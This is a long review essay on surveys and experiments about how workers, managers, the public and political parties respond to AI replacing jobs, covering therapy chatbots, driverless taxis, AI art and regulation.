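Part of the strong association in the last column probably arises because the questions about industry jobs and national politics use the same good-to-bad scale, so people who like or dislike AI in general will tend to answer both similarly. Jacobs acknowledges this, but points to a separate question that asked British workers whether the political and economic system is "rigged" for the rich and powerful. Agreement rose with expected harm to one's industry and was almost unrelated to expecting replacement. Jacobs reports a steeper rise among people who value work for more than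 money, but in the British data their average rise was almost the same as that of workers who value pay. The difference between these groups is clearer, though still modest, for expected harm to politics. None of these associations shows which belief came first, since people who already distrust politics may also expect the worst for their industry.

American polls also find people more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. O'Brien and Sanders report a Fox News poll from March 2026 in which about six in ten registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next five years, but about seven in ten employed voters were not very or not at all concerned about losing their own. In Gallup's February survey of 23,717 workers, 18% thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, including 23% of those at organisations that had adopted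 AI.

### Managers who hear about job losses

Telling people that AI may soon take their jobs does not seem to make them much more worried. In a survey experiment from March 2024, some Americans read that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, others read that experts expected it in 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, concluded that beliefs about automation risk are "stubborn", according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

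Managers were more responsive in an experiment about their plans for their teams. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2026) surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom in November 2025. They showed each manager one of three roughly two-minute videos, chosen at random. One summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, another summarised evidence that it raises productivity, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies. Afterwards the managers said how likely they were to adopt AI in their team, whether they would argue for expanding it, and how they expected staff numbers to change.

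The video about displacement lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI and their willingness to argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. The productivity video had no clear average effect, probably because more than 70% of managers already felt positive about AI and only 13% expected it mainly to displace labour. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, the productivity video did increase willingness to argue for it, by around 0.2 standard deviations.

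The displacement video reduced managers' enthusiasm for AI and also lowered their planned staffing, by 0.2 standard deviations. Managers who learn that AI can do workers' jobs might instead be expected to buy more AI and employ fewer people. Merritt and colleagues interpret the result as a retreat to the status quo, and managers who had planned to hire cut back their plans for AI and for staff more than others did. Seeing fewer benefits and seeing more risks contributed about equally to the fall in enthusiasm for AI, but these beliefs did not explain the fall in planned staffing.

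The video did not change managers' willingness to argue for hiring or against layoffs, so they were not simply taking their workers' side. Merritt and colleagues also recorded intentions immediately after the video, and managers may not act on them when budgets are decided. Still, managers can resist in ways that few other workers can, by delaying a purchase or leaving a system unused, without organising a protest.

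### Where workers and the public disagree

Workers and the public answered different questions about different lists of jobs, so comparisons between them are approximate. Both groups seem to oppose automating art. People in arts, design and media were the least willing to automate their own tasks, and artists are among the workers Americans find it repugnant to replace, so artists who object to AI can expect public sympathy.

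Office workers can expect less sympathy from the public. Americans would readily hand over the work of file clerks and search marketing strategists, and white-collar workers are more likely than manual and service workers to think AI will replace them. But office jobs can still matter to the people who do them. Among professionals, 38% valued purpose most in their work, compared with 33% of craft workers and 31% of service and sales workers. Clerical workers who valued purpose most also wanted more money to quit than those who valued pay most. The public would protect some jobs more than others, even though attachment to work is fairly similar across broad groups of occupations. A file clerk who objects to AI may therefore have to rely on colleagues, a union or a manager who is reluctant to adopt it.

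The disagreement may be reversed in care work, where outsiders can object to replacement even if workers don't feel threatened. Americans strongly reject AI childcare workers, while Jacobs found less fear of replacement among manual and service workers as a group. That group is much broader than childcare, and some people in caring jobs are worried. O'Brien and Sanders describe Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia who regularly uses AI to find services for elderly patients. He considers the human connection in his work important, but he is already planning for AI to replace him.

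Workers and the public agree most about using AI to assist workers. Nearly all respondents in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* favoured this, and most of the workers who told Shao and colleagues why they would hand over a task in effect favoured it too. Both groups may also object when AI replaces staff, but for different reasons. At a nursery, parents may worry about the children, while workers may worry about their wages. Generous severance pay could satisfy some of the workers without addressing the parents' concern.

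Granulo and colleagues' results suggest that onlookers may sometimes be angrier about automation than the people it displaces. In comments to the Technical University of Munich, Fuchs raised the possibility that employee representatives would respond less strongly to job losses from automation than to those from outsourcing. But the same workers considered machines the greater threat to their future employment, which gives a union a reason to fight automation even if its members take the loss less personally.

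## Whether refusals last once people use the AI

Surveys about AI in particular jobs mostly record opinions about services that respondents have never used. Refusal may fade as people use them. A man who rejected AI therapy, for example, might find that a chatbot helps him sleep. But opposition may also grow as people see AI replace workers. A woman who approved of AI file clerks might change her mind when her sister loses a filing job. Riley's warning in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* fits this second prediction. He reasons that "there will be more at stake" once replacement begins.

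Both predictions can be true, because using a service and watching it displace someone are different experiences. It also matters whether attitudes shift for every job or only for some. If opposition rose by ten points for both file clerks and therapists, the public would be more hostile to AI but would still protect the same jobs.

### How many people confide in chatbots

Therapy is a good test of whether refusals last because Americans find replacing therapists with AI repugnant, yet millions of them talk to chatbots about their personal troubles.

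Estimates of how many people turn to AI for emotional or mental health support depend heavily on the question. For Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use chatbots for emotional support. KFF (2026), a health research organization, asked 1,343 adults about using AI for mental health information or advice, which includes looking up symptoms. For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda (2026) asked 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 about their use in a typical week. Her respondents came from a commercial online panel and probably use AI more than most people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries.

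| Survey | People | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults | Emotional support, ever | 10% |
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults under 30 | Emotional support, ever | 20% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | US adults | Mental health information or advice, past year | 16% |
| Ueda, October 2025 | US online panel, 18–49 | Mental health support, at least weekly | 35% |
| Gallup, reported November 2026 | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Companion | 33% |
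| Gallup, reported November 2026 | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Advice of any kind | 68% |

Companionship is much rarer among American adults, at 4% in the Pew survey, according to The Next Web.

Young Americans' use of AI for mental health advice seems to be growing quickly. In February and March 2025, a RAND survey described in Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* found that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked AI for such advice. By November the share was 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, according to KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). Each survey had just over 1,000 respondents, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, but differences in wording might explain some of it.

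Only some of this use resembles therapy. In KFF's poll, 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as they would with a companion, while others had looked up symptoms or compared treatments. Gallup's question about advice could include advice on homework or a haircut. Someone can also consistently reject AI as a replacement for therapists and still use it for comfort. Eriksson and colleagues' participants found AI emotional support in a crisis just about acceptable.

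### Replacement, supplement or no therapist at all

Of the 638 people in Ueda's sample who used AI weekly for their mental health, 20% had never seen a mental health professional. Ueda asked the rest whether their visits had changed since they started using AI.

| History with professionals | Share of AI users | Fewer visits | Same | More visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing one now | 27% | 16% | 59% | 26% |
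| Saw one in the past | 53% | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Never saw one | 20% | – | – | – |

Among people in treatment, AI looks more like a supplement, since more of them reported extra visits than fewer. The second row looks more like replacement, but some of these people may have left therapy because they recovered or ran out of money, and turned to AI later. And if AI did persuade someone to quit, that person would now count as a past client, which makes AI look more like a supplement in the figures for current clients. Ueda's survey was taken at a single time and relied on memory, so it cannot show that AI caused any of the changes.

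Therapists also see patients using AI alongside therapy. Three in four US psychologists have patients who have talked about using AI, according to an American Psychological Association survey reported in Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). This figure doesn't measure the share of patients who use AI, because a psychologist with one such patient counts as much as one with thirty.

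For other people, the alternative to AI is no professional help. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. About one in five of those who used AI for any health question said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason. Still, KFF's percentages imply that most people who used AI for mental health had insurance. Among everyone who used it for mental health, 42% followed up with a mental health professional. The other 58% include people who only wanted to look something up, so not all of them went without care they needed.

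Gallup found that about 93% of the young people it surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% used AI as a companion. Even if the other 7% all used AI this way, at least 26 of the 33 points, or nearly four in five companion users, were people with a strong friendship. A lack of close friends therefore does not explain why most of them used AI, although they may have spent less time with their friends as a result. Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led to the use or the reverse.

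### What users think of it

People who have used AI rate it more highly than people who have not, as we would expect if experience wears refusal down. In KFF's poll, 62% of people who had used AI for mental health trusted it to give reliable information on the subject, compared with 16% of those who had not. Ueda's respondents as a whole rated seeking help from human professionals about 1.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than seeking help from AI. Among the heaviest users, who typically spent hours a week discussing their problems with AI, the difference disappeared for general mental health concerns, though only 56 of them answered that question.

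These comparisons can't separate the effect of using AI from the reasons people had for trying it. Someone who trusts AI is more likely to confide in it, and someone who tried it and hated it may have stopped using it. Ueda found that AI users and non-users had similar opinions of human counselors, so the users were not simply people who disliked counselors.

Using AI also can't change the minds of people who avoid it. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, and roughly seven in ten of them told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people with stronger moral objections to AI used it less, so the firmest opponents may be the last to get the experience that could change their minds.

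Young Americans are evidence against the first prediction. They use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, but they are also the most likely to think this is harmful. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 49% of adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% said they do more to help (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Among people aged 65 and over, 32% said hurt, 11% said help and 40% were unsure. Familiarity may give people firmer opinions in both directions without making them more favorable overall.

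### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi does the driver's whole job, so it clearly replaces the driver rather than assisting one. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* quotes an abstract in which Friis and Riley give autonomous vehicles as an example of a beneficial technology that society often resists. Passengers can learn within minutes whether the car brakes smoothly, but residents who never ride in one still have to share the road with it.

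Riding in an automated car seems to increase trust. *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) surveyed Chinese students before and after a test ride and found that they trusted the technology more afterwards. Living near such cars may have a similar effect. *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles* (Penmetsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing self-driving cars. Respondents who had encountered one on the street expected greater safety benefits than those who had not.

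Both studies support the first prediction, but they barely test the second. The cars still had a human on board who could take over, and no taxi driver had lost work to them. A city where driverless taxis have cut drivers' incomes would be a much better test. Residents there could consider the cars safe and still want to limit them for the drivers' sake.

Most people have never ridden in a self-driving vehicle, and national opinion has changed slowly. The American motoring organization AAA reported in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) that 13% of US drivers would trust one to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, while about six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

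### Art with an AI label

Friis and Riley's respondents also found it repugnant to replace artists with AI. Art allows an unusually clean experiment, because researchers can show people the same picture and change only what they say about who made it. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) randomly labelled AI-made paintings as made by a human or by AI. Participants liked the paintings more with the human label, and rated them as more beautiful, more profound and worth more.

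*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found the same kind of penalty in six experiments with 2,965 people. The penalty appeared even when participants said they could not tell the AI's work from a human's, or believed a human had worked with the AI. People may therefore welcome AI assistance less in art than in most other jobs.

Better AI would not remove this penalty, since the picture is identical under both labels. That suggests the resistance could last. But people may still buy a picture they value less. A café owner might think an AI print is worth half as much as a painting, but choose it because it costs a twentieth as much. Riley observes that buyers in some markets care about how a product was made as well as its price, but they can act on that only if someone tells them how it was made.

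Bellaiche and colleagues also found that people who viewed AI favorably marked down art labelled as AI-made less for profundity and worth, so this penalty could shrink if AI becomes more popular. But Horton and colleagues found that seeing work labelled as AI-made led participants to judge human work as more creative, so some buyers may value human artists more as AI pictures spread. Neither team followed the same people over time, so their results can't show which effect would be stronger.

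### Who has hardened since 2021

Park breaks down by age the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Concern has risen most in the youngest group, but among adults aged 50 to 64 it has fallen 12 points since 2023. Chatbot use rose in every age group over this period, so more use has accompanied both rising and falling concern. The groups don't contain the same people each year, because someone who was 28 in 2021 was in the next group by 2026.

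Expectations about jobs fit the second prediction somewhat better. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 64% to 71%. But these are forecasts, and they don't show whether respondents had seen AI replace anyone or had changed their minds about which workers to protect.

### Using what one would ban

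Polls can make people look more inconsistent than they are. One in five adults under 30 uses chatbots for emotional support, and about half think chatbots hurt lonely people who turn to them, but those could be entirely different people. The February Pew survey gives firmer evidence of overlap, since 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected AI to harm society. Those shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the age group, or about one in five of its chatbot users, must have both used chatbots and expected harm. Similarly, KFF found that 65% of people who had entered their own medical information into an AI tool were concerned about the privacy of that information.

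People can also use AI privately and still want the law to restrict it. A woman on a six-month waiting list for therapy might talk to a chatbot every night while she waits. She could still support a law that reserves therapy for licensed humans if she thought it would make her insurer pay for one. Such a law could affect whether clinics employ therapists, which her own chatbot use barely influences. She might also trust herself to use a chatbot sensibly but want to keep it away from her 14-year-old son. Or she might want to stop clinics from replacing staff with AI without restricting private conversations.

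Much of this use is hidden from other people. Of the young Americans who had asked AI for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI*. They may not be ashamed of using AI, since many people keep their mental health private anyway. But when users stay silent, their friends and representatives may hear more about objections to AI therapy than about its use.

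### An experiment that could separate the predictions

To test both predictions, researchers would have to vary separately whether people use the AI and whether they see it replace workers. They could recruit people in a city where driverless taxis are about to launch and ask whether AI should replace taxi drivers, therapists and file clerks, and whether the law should forbid it. They would then give a random half of them free rides for six months. They would also send a separately chosen random half accurate monthly reports about local drivers losing work, and send the rest reports about something unrelated. Everyone would answer the original questions again at the end of the six months and a year later.

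If using AI makes people less opposed to it taking jobs, support for replacing drivers should rise among people offered free rides. Support should fall among those who received the reports about drivers if seeing workers replaced makes people more opposed. The answers about therapists and file clerks would show whether people had changed their minds only about drivers or about AI in general. Free rides are also safer to assign at random than AI therapy, which could harm someone in a crisis.

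The experiment would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in support from either treatment, assuming support starts near 50%. It would need about four times as many to test whether rides soften the effect of the reports by five points. The researchers would have to compare everyone offered rides, including those who never took one, with everyone not offered them. Comparing riders with non-riders would bring back the problem in KFF's and Ueda's figures, because the people most opposed to driverless taxis would be the least likely to ride.

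## When job fears become political demands

Suppose an insurance company buys AI software and lays off 200 claims clerks. Before any law changes, people have to notice the layoffs, blame AI rather than a bad year or a foreign competitor, and want the government to act. A party also has to offer what they want. Much of the research on these steps concerns factories, so it is an imperfect guide to what happens when AI replaces office workers.

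### Who gets the blame

*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that most people in the United States and Germany see digital technologies and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worry about their own prospects. Concern fell when participants received scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labor market. The paper first appeared in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, so people may be harder to reassure now.

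The cause of a job loss affects what people want done about it. Di Tella and Rodrik tested this in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020) with a news article they wrote about a garment plant that faced closure, with 900 jobs at risk. In mid-2018 they showed versions of it to Americans recruited online and analyzed 5,685 responses. The versions with a closure differed only in the reason for it. In each, an employee warned that many workers would become unemployed and the rest would have to take lower-paying jobs. A control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no closure.

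Everyone then chose one response for the federal government: do nothing, give financial help such as unemployment pay or training to workers who lost their jobs, or restrict garment imports. The table shows the share who chose import restrictions, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The first column also includes people in the political center.

| Reason for the closure | Everyone | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
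|---|---|---|---|
| No closure (control) | 9% | 7% | 17% |
| Bad management | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| New technology | 14% | 8% | 25% |
| Falling demand | 15% | 9% | 29% |
| Production moves to France | 23% | 14% | 45% |
| Production moves to Cambodia | 29% | 16% | 56% |
| Cambodia, with a mention of labor abuses | 29% | 19% | 50% |

The workers' prospects were equally bad in every closure, but a move to Cambodia raised support for import restrictions by 20 points, while new technology raised it by only 5. Among Clinton supporters, new technology made almost no difference to that support. People therefore seem to care about who or what took the jobs, not only about the harm to the workers.

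Financial help suits workers who lose their jobs to machines better than a tariff does. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, about 70% of the control group chose financial help. Blaming the job losses on technology did not reliably raise that share; only blaming them on bad management did. The researchers suggest that people did not want to reward the failed managers, who would also benefit from a tariff.

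Participants in the experiment could not choose to restrict automation itself, so some of the 14% who chose import restrictions after reading about automation may have wanted to slow automation and picked the closest option. The results show that automation provokes less demand for import restrictions than offshoring does, but not how many people would have restricted automation if they could.

Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, argues that people tend not to demand limits on automation. Americans like technology even though they worry that it displaces workers. Wu concludes from a survey experiment that they respond to the threat of automation by supporting policies against outsiders, which they believe could improve wages and employment. In a related experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration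 Fears*, participants chose what percentage of different kinds of workers a company should lay off. Those who read that the company was adopting technology to automate jobs chose to lay off a larger share of immigrants than those who read that it was restructuring.

People who wrongly blame foreigners for job losses may not redirect their anger when they learn that automation was the cause. Di Tella and Rodrik told their participants why jobs were lost, and some who read about automation still chose a tariff. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports on three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang showed people evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs. They did not change their views on immigration or trade.

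If the claims clerks' neighbors react in the same way, the layoffs could increase support for limits on outsourcing or work visas but not for limits on AI. Another experiment, in the United States and Canada, compared generative AI with offshoring. According to a summary by the website PoliSciData, people preferred AI overall, especially American Democrats, and may care about AI's effect on prices as well as on employment. People in a town that lost its clerks might be angry, while customers elsewhere might welcome cheaper insurance.

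### Support for rules on AI

Other researchers have asked people directly about technology policy, which was not among the options Di Tella and Rodrik gave their participants. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) cites work by Heinrich and Witko, Kuo and colleagues, and Haslberger and colleagues as evidence that people have views on how fast technology should spread and how strictly governments should regulate it, as well as on how to compensate those who lose out. Some people want to slow technological change or protect existing work, while others want to speed up digitalization or invest in skills, depending on what they think they and society will gain.

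In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

Lundgren and Tallberg then estimated how each characteristic was related to support for regulation while holding the others constant. These are some of the differences, in points on the seven-point scale:

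| Comparison | Difference in support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI mainly as a risk, not an opportunity | +0.63 | 0.49 to 0.78 |
| High education, not low | +0.66 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| High income, not low | +0.62 | 0.49 to 0.76 |
| Aged 65 or over, not 18–34 | +0.60 | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| Professional or manager, not outside the labor force | −0.08 | −0.24 to 0.08 |
| Skilled non-manual worker, not outside the labor force | −0.01 | −0.16 to 0.15 |
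| Manual worker, not outside the labor force | −0.09 | −0.25 to 0.08 |

Perceived risk predicts support for regulation, but occupation does not. Manual workers and professionals with the same education, income and other characteristics gave almost identical answers. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worry about AI and jobs is widely shared rather than concentrated among the workers most at risk.

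Other explanations are possible. Respondents may have been thinking about deepfakes or surveillance, since the question did not mention jobs. Lundgren and Tallberg sorted workers into only three groups, which are too broad to separate a childcare worker from a hairdresser or a therapist from a biostatistician. Because occupation strongly affects income, holding income constant may remove part of the difference that occupation makes. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and careless answers could hide a small difference. Lundgren and Tallberg did not preregister this part of the analysis, which was exploratory.

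The measure of risk is also about society, since respondents said whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk "to human society". Someone with a secure job could therefore score high. This fits Jacobs' finding that political pessimism rose with expected harm to a worker's industry, but not with the expectation of being replaced. People who worry about AI's effects on everyone may be a larger source of political demands than people who expect to lose their own jobs.

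In a second part of the survey, respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a workplace proposal if it aimed to protect people from AI harms than if it aimed to promote innovation. The gap was about the same for policing and slightly larger for warfare, at almost 14 points. Respondents therefore did not favor caution more strongly in the workplace than in the other two areas.

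Respondents were also less interested in government control of workplace AI. In policing and warfare, they were 3 to 5 points more likely to choose rules written by governments than by technology firms, but in the workplace there was no clear difference. Supporters of a law to stop employers from replacing workers would need the public to trust governments with that decision, and these answers are only weak evidence that it does.

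Social position affected what kind of regulation people wanted. Lundgren and Tallberg compared highly educated, high-income professionals and managers with people who had none of these characteristics. The preference for safety over innovation was about 8.5 points weaker in the more privileged group. Educated, high-income people may therefore agree more strongly that AI needs rules but be less willing to give up innovation for them. This comparison can't separate the effect of occupation from the effects of education and income.

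It is less clear whether support for regulation follows party lines. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear relationship between support and left-right ideology, measured by views on income equality, public ownership and government responsibility. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment, measured by how people intended to vote. Both findings can be true if voters take cues from their parties that differ from what their economic values would predict. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects also tended to follow existing political divisions. Politicians could exploit those divisions, so parties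 have a large influence on whether job fears become demands for regulation.

### Automation risk and the radical right

Workers can also respond to a threat by changing how they vote. Chueri and Törnberg cite several studies that link exposure to automation with support for radical-right parties, including work by Anelli and colleagues on industrial robots and by Im and colleagues on the "losers of automation". This fits the evidence on blame, because some voters want restrictions on foreigners even when the threat is a machine, and these parties promise to restrict immigration.

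*Automation risks versus skill requirements* (Westerman, Andersson and Lindh, 2026) questions whether automation explains votes for the radical right. It used the European Social Survey to compare people in different occupations. People whose jobs required less skill expected more economic difficulty, were more supportive of redistribution and were more likely to vote for the radical right. Automation risk was generally no longer related to these outcomes once the paper accounted for skill.

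Suppose warehouse workers vote for the radical right more often than architects do, and automation threatens their jobs more. The difference in votes could come from that threat or from other differences between low-skilled and high-skilled work, such as pay, security and hopes for the future. Westerman and colleagues' results support the second explanation. If they are right, AI that threatens architects' jobs won't necessarily make architects vote like warehouse workers. But AI could also reduce the value of architects' skills, and votes cast when those skills were still scarce are a poor guide to how architects would vote after that.

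Financial hardship may not explain the votes either. *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (Mutz, 2018) followed the same Americans from 2012 to 2016 to test whether people "left behind" by job loss or stagnant wages turned to Donald Trump. It attributes his support to status threat, the fear that one's group is losing its standing, rather than to hardship. The study was not about automation, but it is a reason not to assume that people who lose work will vote on that basis.

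Even if automation pushes some workers toward the radical right, their votes would amount to a demand for limits on AI only if the parties they support took up the issue.

### What parties propose

Chueri and Törnberg examined what parties said about AI and work in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They first searched for words related to AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 speeches. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to identify the ones about work and label how each speaker described AI's effects and what the speaker wanted to do about them. They did not tell the model the speaker's party. The model's judgments about whether a speech was about AI and work matched a human coder's for 97.8% of 538 speeches. Agreement with a second coder was 85.8% on 190 speeches chosen to be difficult.

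Only 5,317 speeches, about 0.35% of the total, were about AI and work. The share roughly tripled over the period, from about 0.2% in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026, but the subject is still a tiny part of parliamentary debate. When politicians did propose a response, it was usually to encourage AI:

| Response | Examples | Share of proposed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure, public AI strategies | 55.2% |
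| Regulation and restriction | Worker rights, safeguards, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining, lifelong learning, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

Based on earlier research on automation, Chueri and Törnberg expected others in their field to predict a debate about compensation, but politicians hardly mentioned it. They suggest that too few people may have lost out to AI so far to form a stable group of voters. Existing benefits may be another reason, since a laid-off clerk can often claim unemployment insurance whether or not AI was the cause. The contrast with public opinion is still large. Around 70% of Di Tella and Rodrik's control group chose financial help for workers, though they had only three options, none of which was to invest in technology.

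The category of regulation and restriction covers much more than protecting jobs from AI. In an exploratory analysis, Chueri and Törnberg found that 36.1% of it concerned copyright, creative work and the media. Safeguards against job displacement made up 27.2%, and regulation designed to be compatible with innovation made up 23.7%. The remaining 13.0% covered platform work, human oversight and algorithms that manage workers. Safeguards against displacement were therefore only about 6% of all proposed responses, but that was more than twice the share for compensation.

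Parties paid similar attention to AI and work but described the issue very differently. The radical left described AI as a threat to workers in about nine in ten of its speeches that clearly assessed AI's effects, and it mostly proposed regulation and restriction. Greens also leaned toward describing a threat but proposed regulation and enablement about equally often. Social democrats, historically the main party family of organized labor, mentioned threats and opportunities at similar rates and favored enablement overall.

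Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunities in roughly 80% to 86% of these speeches and threats in about a third; some speeches mentioned both. All four mainly proposed enablement. Training was about equally common in every party family, probably because it suits both politicians who want faster adoption and those who want to protect workers from it.

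Parties in government were more positive about AI than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg adjusted for party family, country and year. Ministers are responsible for growth and may be using AI to modernize public services, while opposition politicians can criticize the results. But the gap between government and opposition was smaller than the gap between the radical left and the right.

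### Why the radical right leaves AI job loss alone

Radical right parties are enthusiastic about AI, even though they win votes from workers threatened by automation and would seem to have good reason to campaign against it. Chueri and Törnberg explain this enthusiasm by the political language these parties already use. Their politicians talk about national strength, sovereignty and the danger of falling behind other countries, and they can easily present AI as a way to win that competition. Limiting how employers use AI would require stronger workplace regulation and labor protection, which fit less well with what these parties usually promise.

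The experiments on blame suggest another reason. If voters who feel threatened by machines will accept tariffs or immigration limits as a response, a radical-right party can appeal to them without mentioning AI. It can promise the laid-off claims clerks fewer foreign workers while promising their former employer faster AI adoption. This is an inference from separate studies; Chueri and Törnberg did not examine what the parties' voters wanted.

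Few people have lost jobs to AI so far, but that can't fully explain the radical right's position, because the radical left describes AI as a threat anyway. The radical right could change its position if layoffs became more visible. Blaming AI job losses on foreign technology companies or a wealthy elite would fit its existing language. The speeches end in April 2026, before Gallup's August poll found that more American workers feared for their jobs.

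Speeches also don't reliably predict laws. A government can pass a restriction that few politicians discuss, because a union or an industry asked for it, and a party can talk about protecting workers for years without passing anything. But the speeches do show that voters who want limits on AI at work have had few parties to choose from. Chueri and Törnberg raise the possibility that public unease has grown faster than parties have developed positions in response, but they can't confirm it because opinion surveys cover different countries and periods.

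### Whether it matters whose job it is

None of these studies tests whether people demand more from politics when AI replaces childcare workers than when it replaces file clerks. Di Tella and Rodrik varied the cause of the closure but used the same garment plant each time. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents by occupation but did not ask which occupations they wanted to protect.

In the parliamentary speeches, creative work is the only kind of work that is a leading topic in the debate on regulation, and artists are among the workers Americans find it repugnant to replace. Politicians may be responding to the public's sense that art should come from people, or equally to publishers, musicians and broadcasters, who were already organized to defend copyright. Childcare workers and clergy score even higher on Friis and Riley's repugnance scale, yet neither is among the main topics. But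 AI has barely begun to replace them, so politicians have had little reason to discuss it.

Occupation could also matter because workers differ in their political resources. White-collar workers in Jacobs' survey were more likely than manual workers to expect AI to replace them, so AI may affect voters whom earlier automation did not. Office workers and professionals might get more attention from politicians than garment workers did, even if the public feels less protective of their jobs.

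Researchers could test how the public responds to such layoffs by adapting the article about the garment plant. In the new version, an employer would lay off 900 childcare workers or 900 file clerks, either because AI can now do the work equally well or because managers made costly mistakes. Both groups would have the same pay and severance. Participants would then choose whether the government should do nothing, compensate the workers, retrain them, restrict AI, or restrict imports and immigration.

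The versions about bad management are necessary because people may simply feel sorrier for childcare workers. Suppose 60% want to restrict AI when it replaces childcare workers and 35% when it replaces file clerks, a gap of 25 points. If the gap is 5 points when managers are to blame, then 20 points come from the combination of AI and that particular job:

(60 − 35) − (25 − 20) = 20

With about 3,100 participants, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points if support for restricting AI is near 50%. They would need about four times as many participants for the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Using several occupations from each end of the repugnance scale would also be better, since childcare workers and file clerks differ in many ways besides how people feel about replacing them. To see whether participants would act on their answers,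 the researchers could add a donation choice, as Chan and Kurtis plan to do, or a choice between a candidate who promises restrictions and one who promises compensation.

To test whether politicians follow the public's sense of which jobs to protect, researchers could record every occupation mentioned in the 5,317 speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied and compare the list with Friis and Riley's repugnance scores. If politicians do follow it, they should call for restrictions more often when they mention therapists or childcare workers than when they mention clerks, even when the jobs are equally exposed to AI.

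## Rules that reserve jobs for humans

Politicians rarely propose limits on AI at work, but human-only rules already protect some workers. These are laws or labor contracts that require a human to do a given job or make a given decision. In the United States, they cover therapists in two states and dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Truck drivers in California fought for such a rule but did not get one.

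These rules might come from the public's moral feelings, workers' organized power, or concern for safety. Each explanation predicts which jobs get protection and how the rules are worded.

If moral feeling determines which jobs the law reserves for humans, we would expect legislators to protect the jobs that rank highest on Friis and Riley's repugnance scale, such as clergy, childcare workers and therapists, whether or not the workers have a union. We would also expect the rules to apply however well AI performs, because better performance doesn't weaken resistance based on principle.

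If organized power determines which jobs are protected, we would expect the rules to favor workers who can stop production or whose profession can lobby for them, even when the public would gladly let a machine do their work. We would also expect the rules to protect the jobs and pay of union members but not those of similar workers outside the union.

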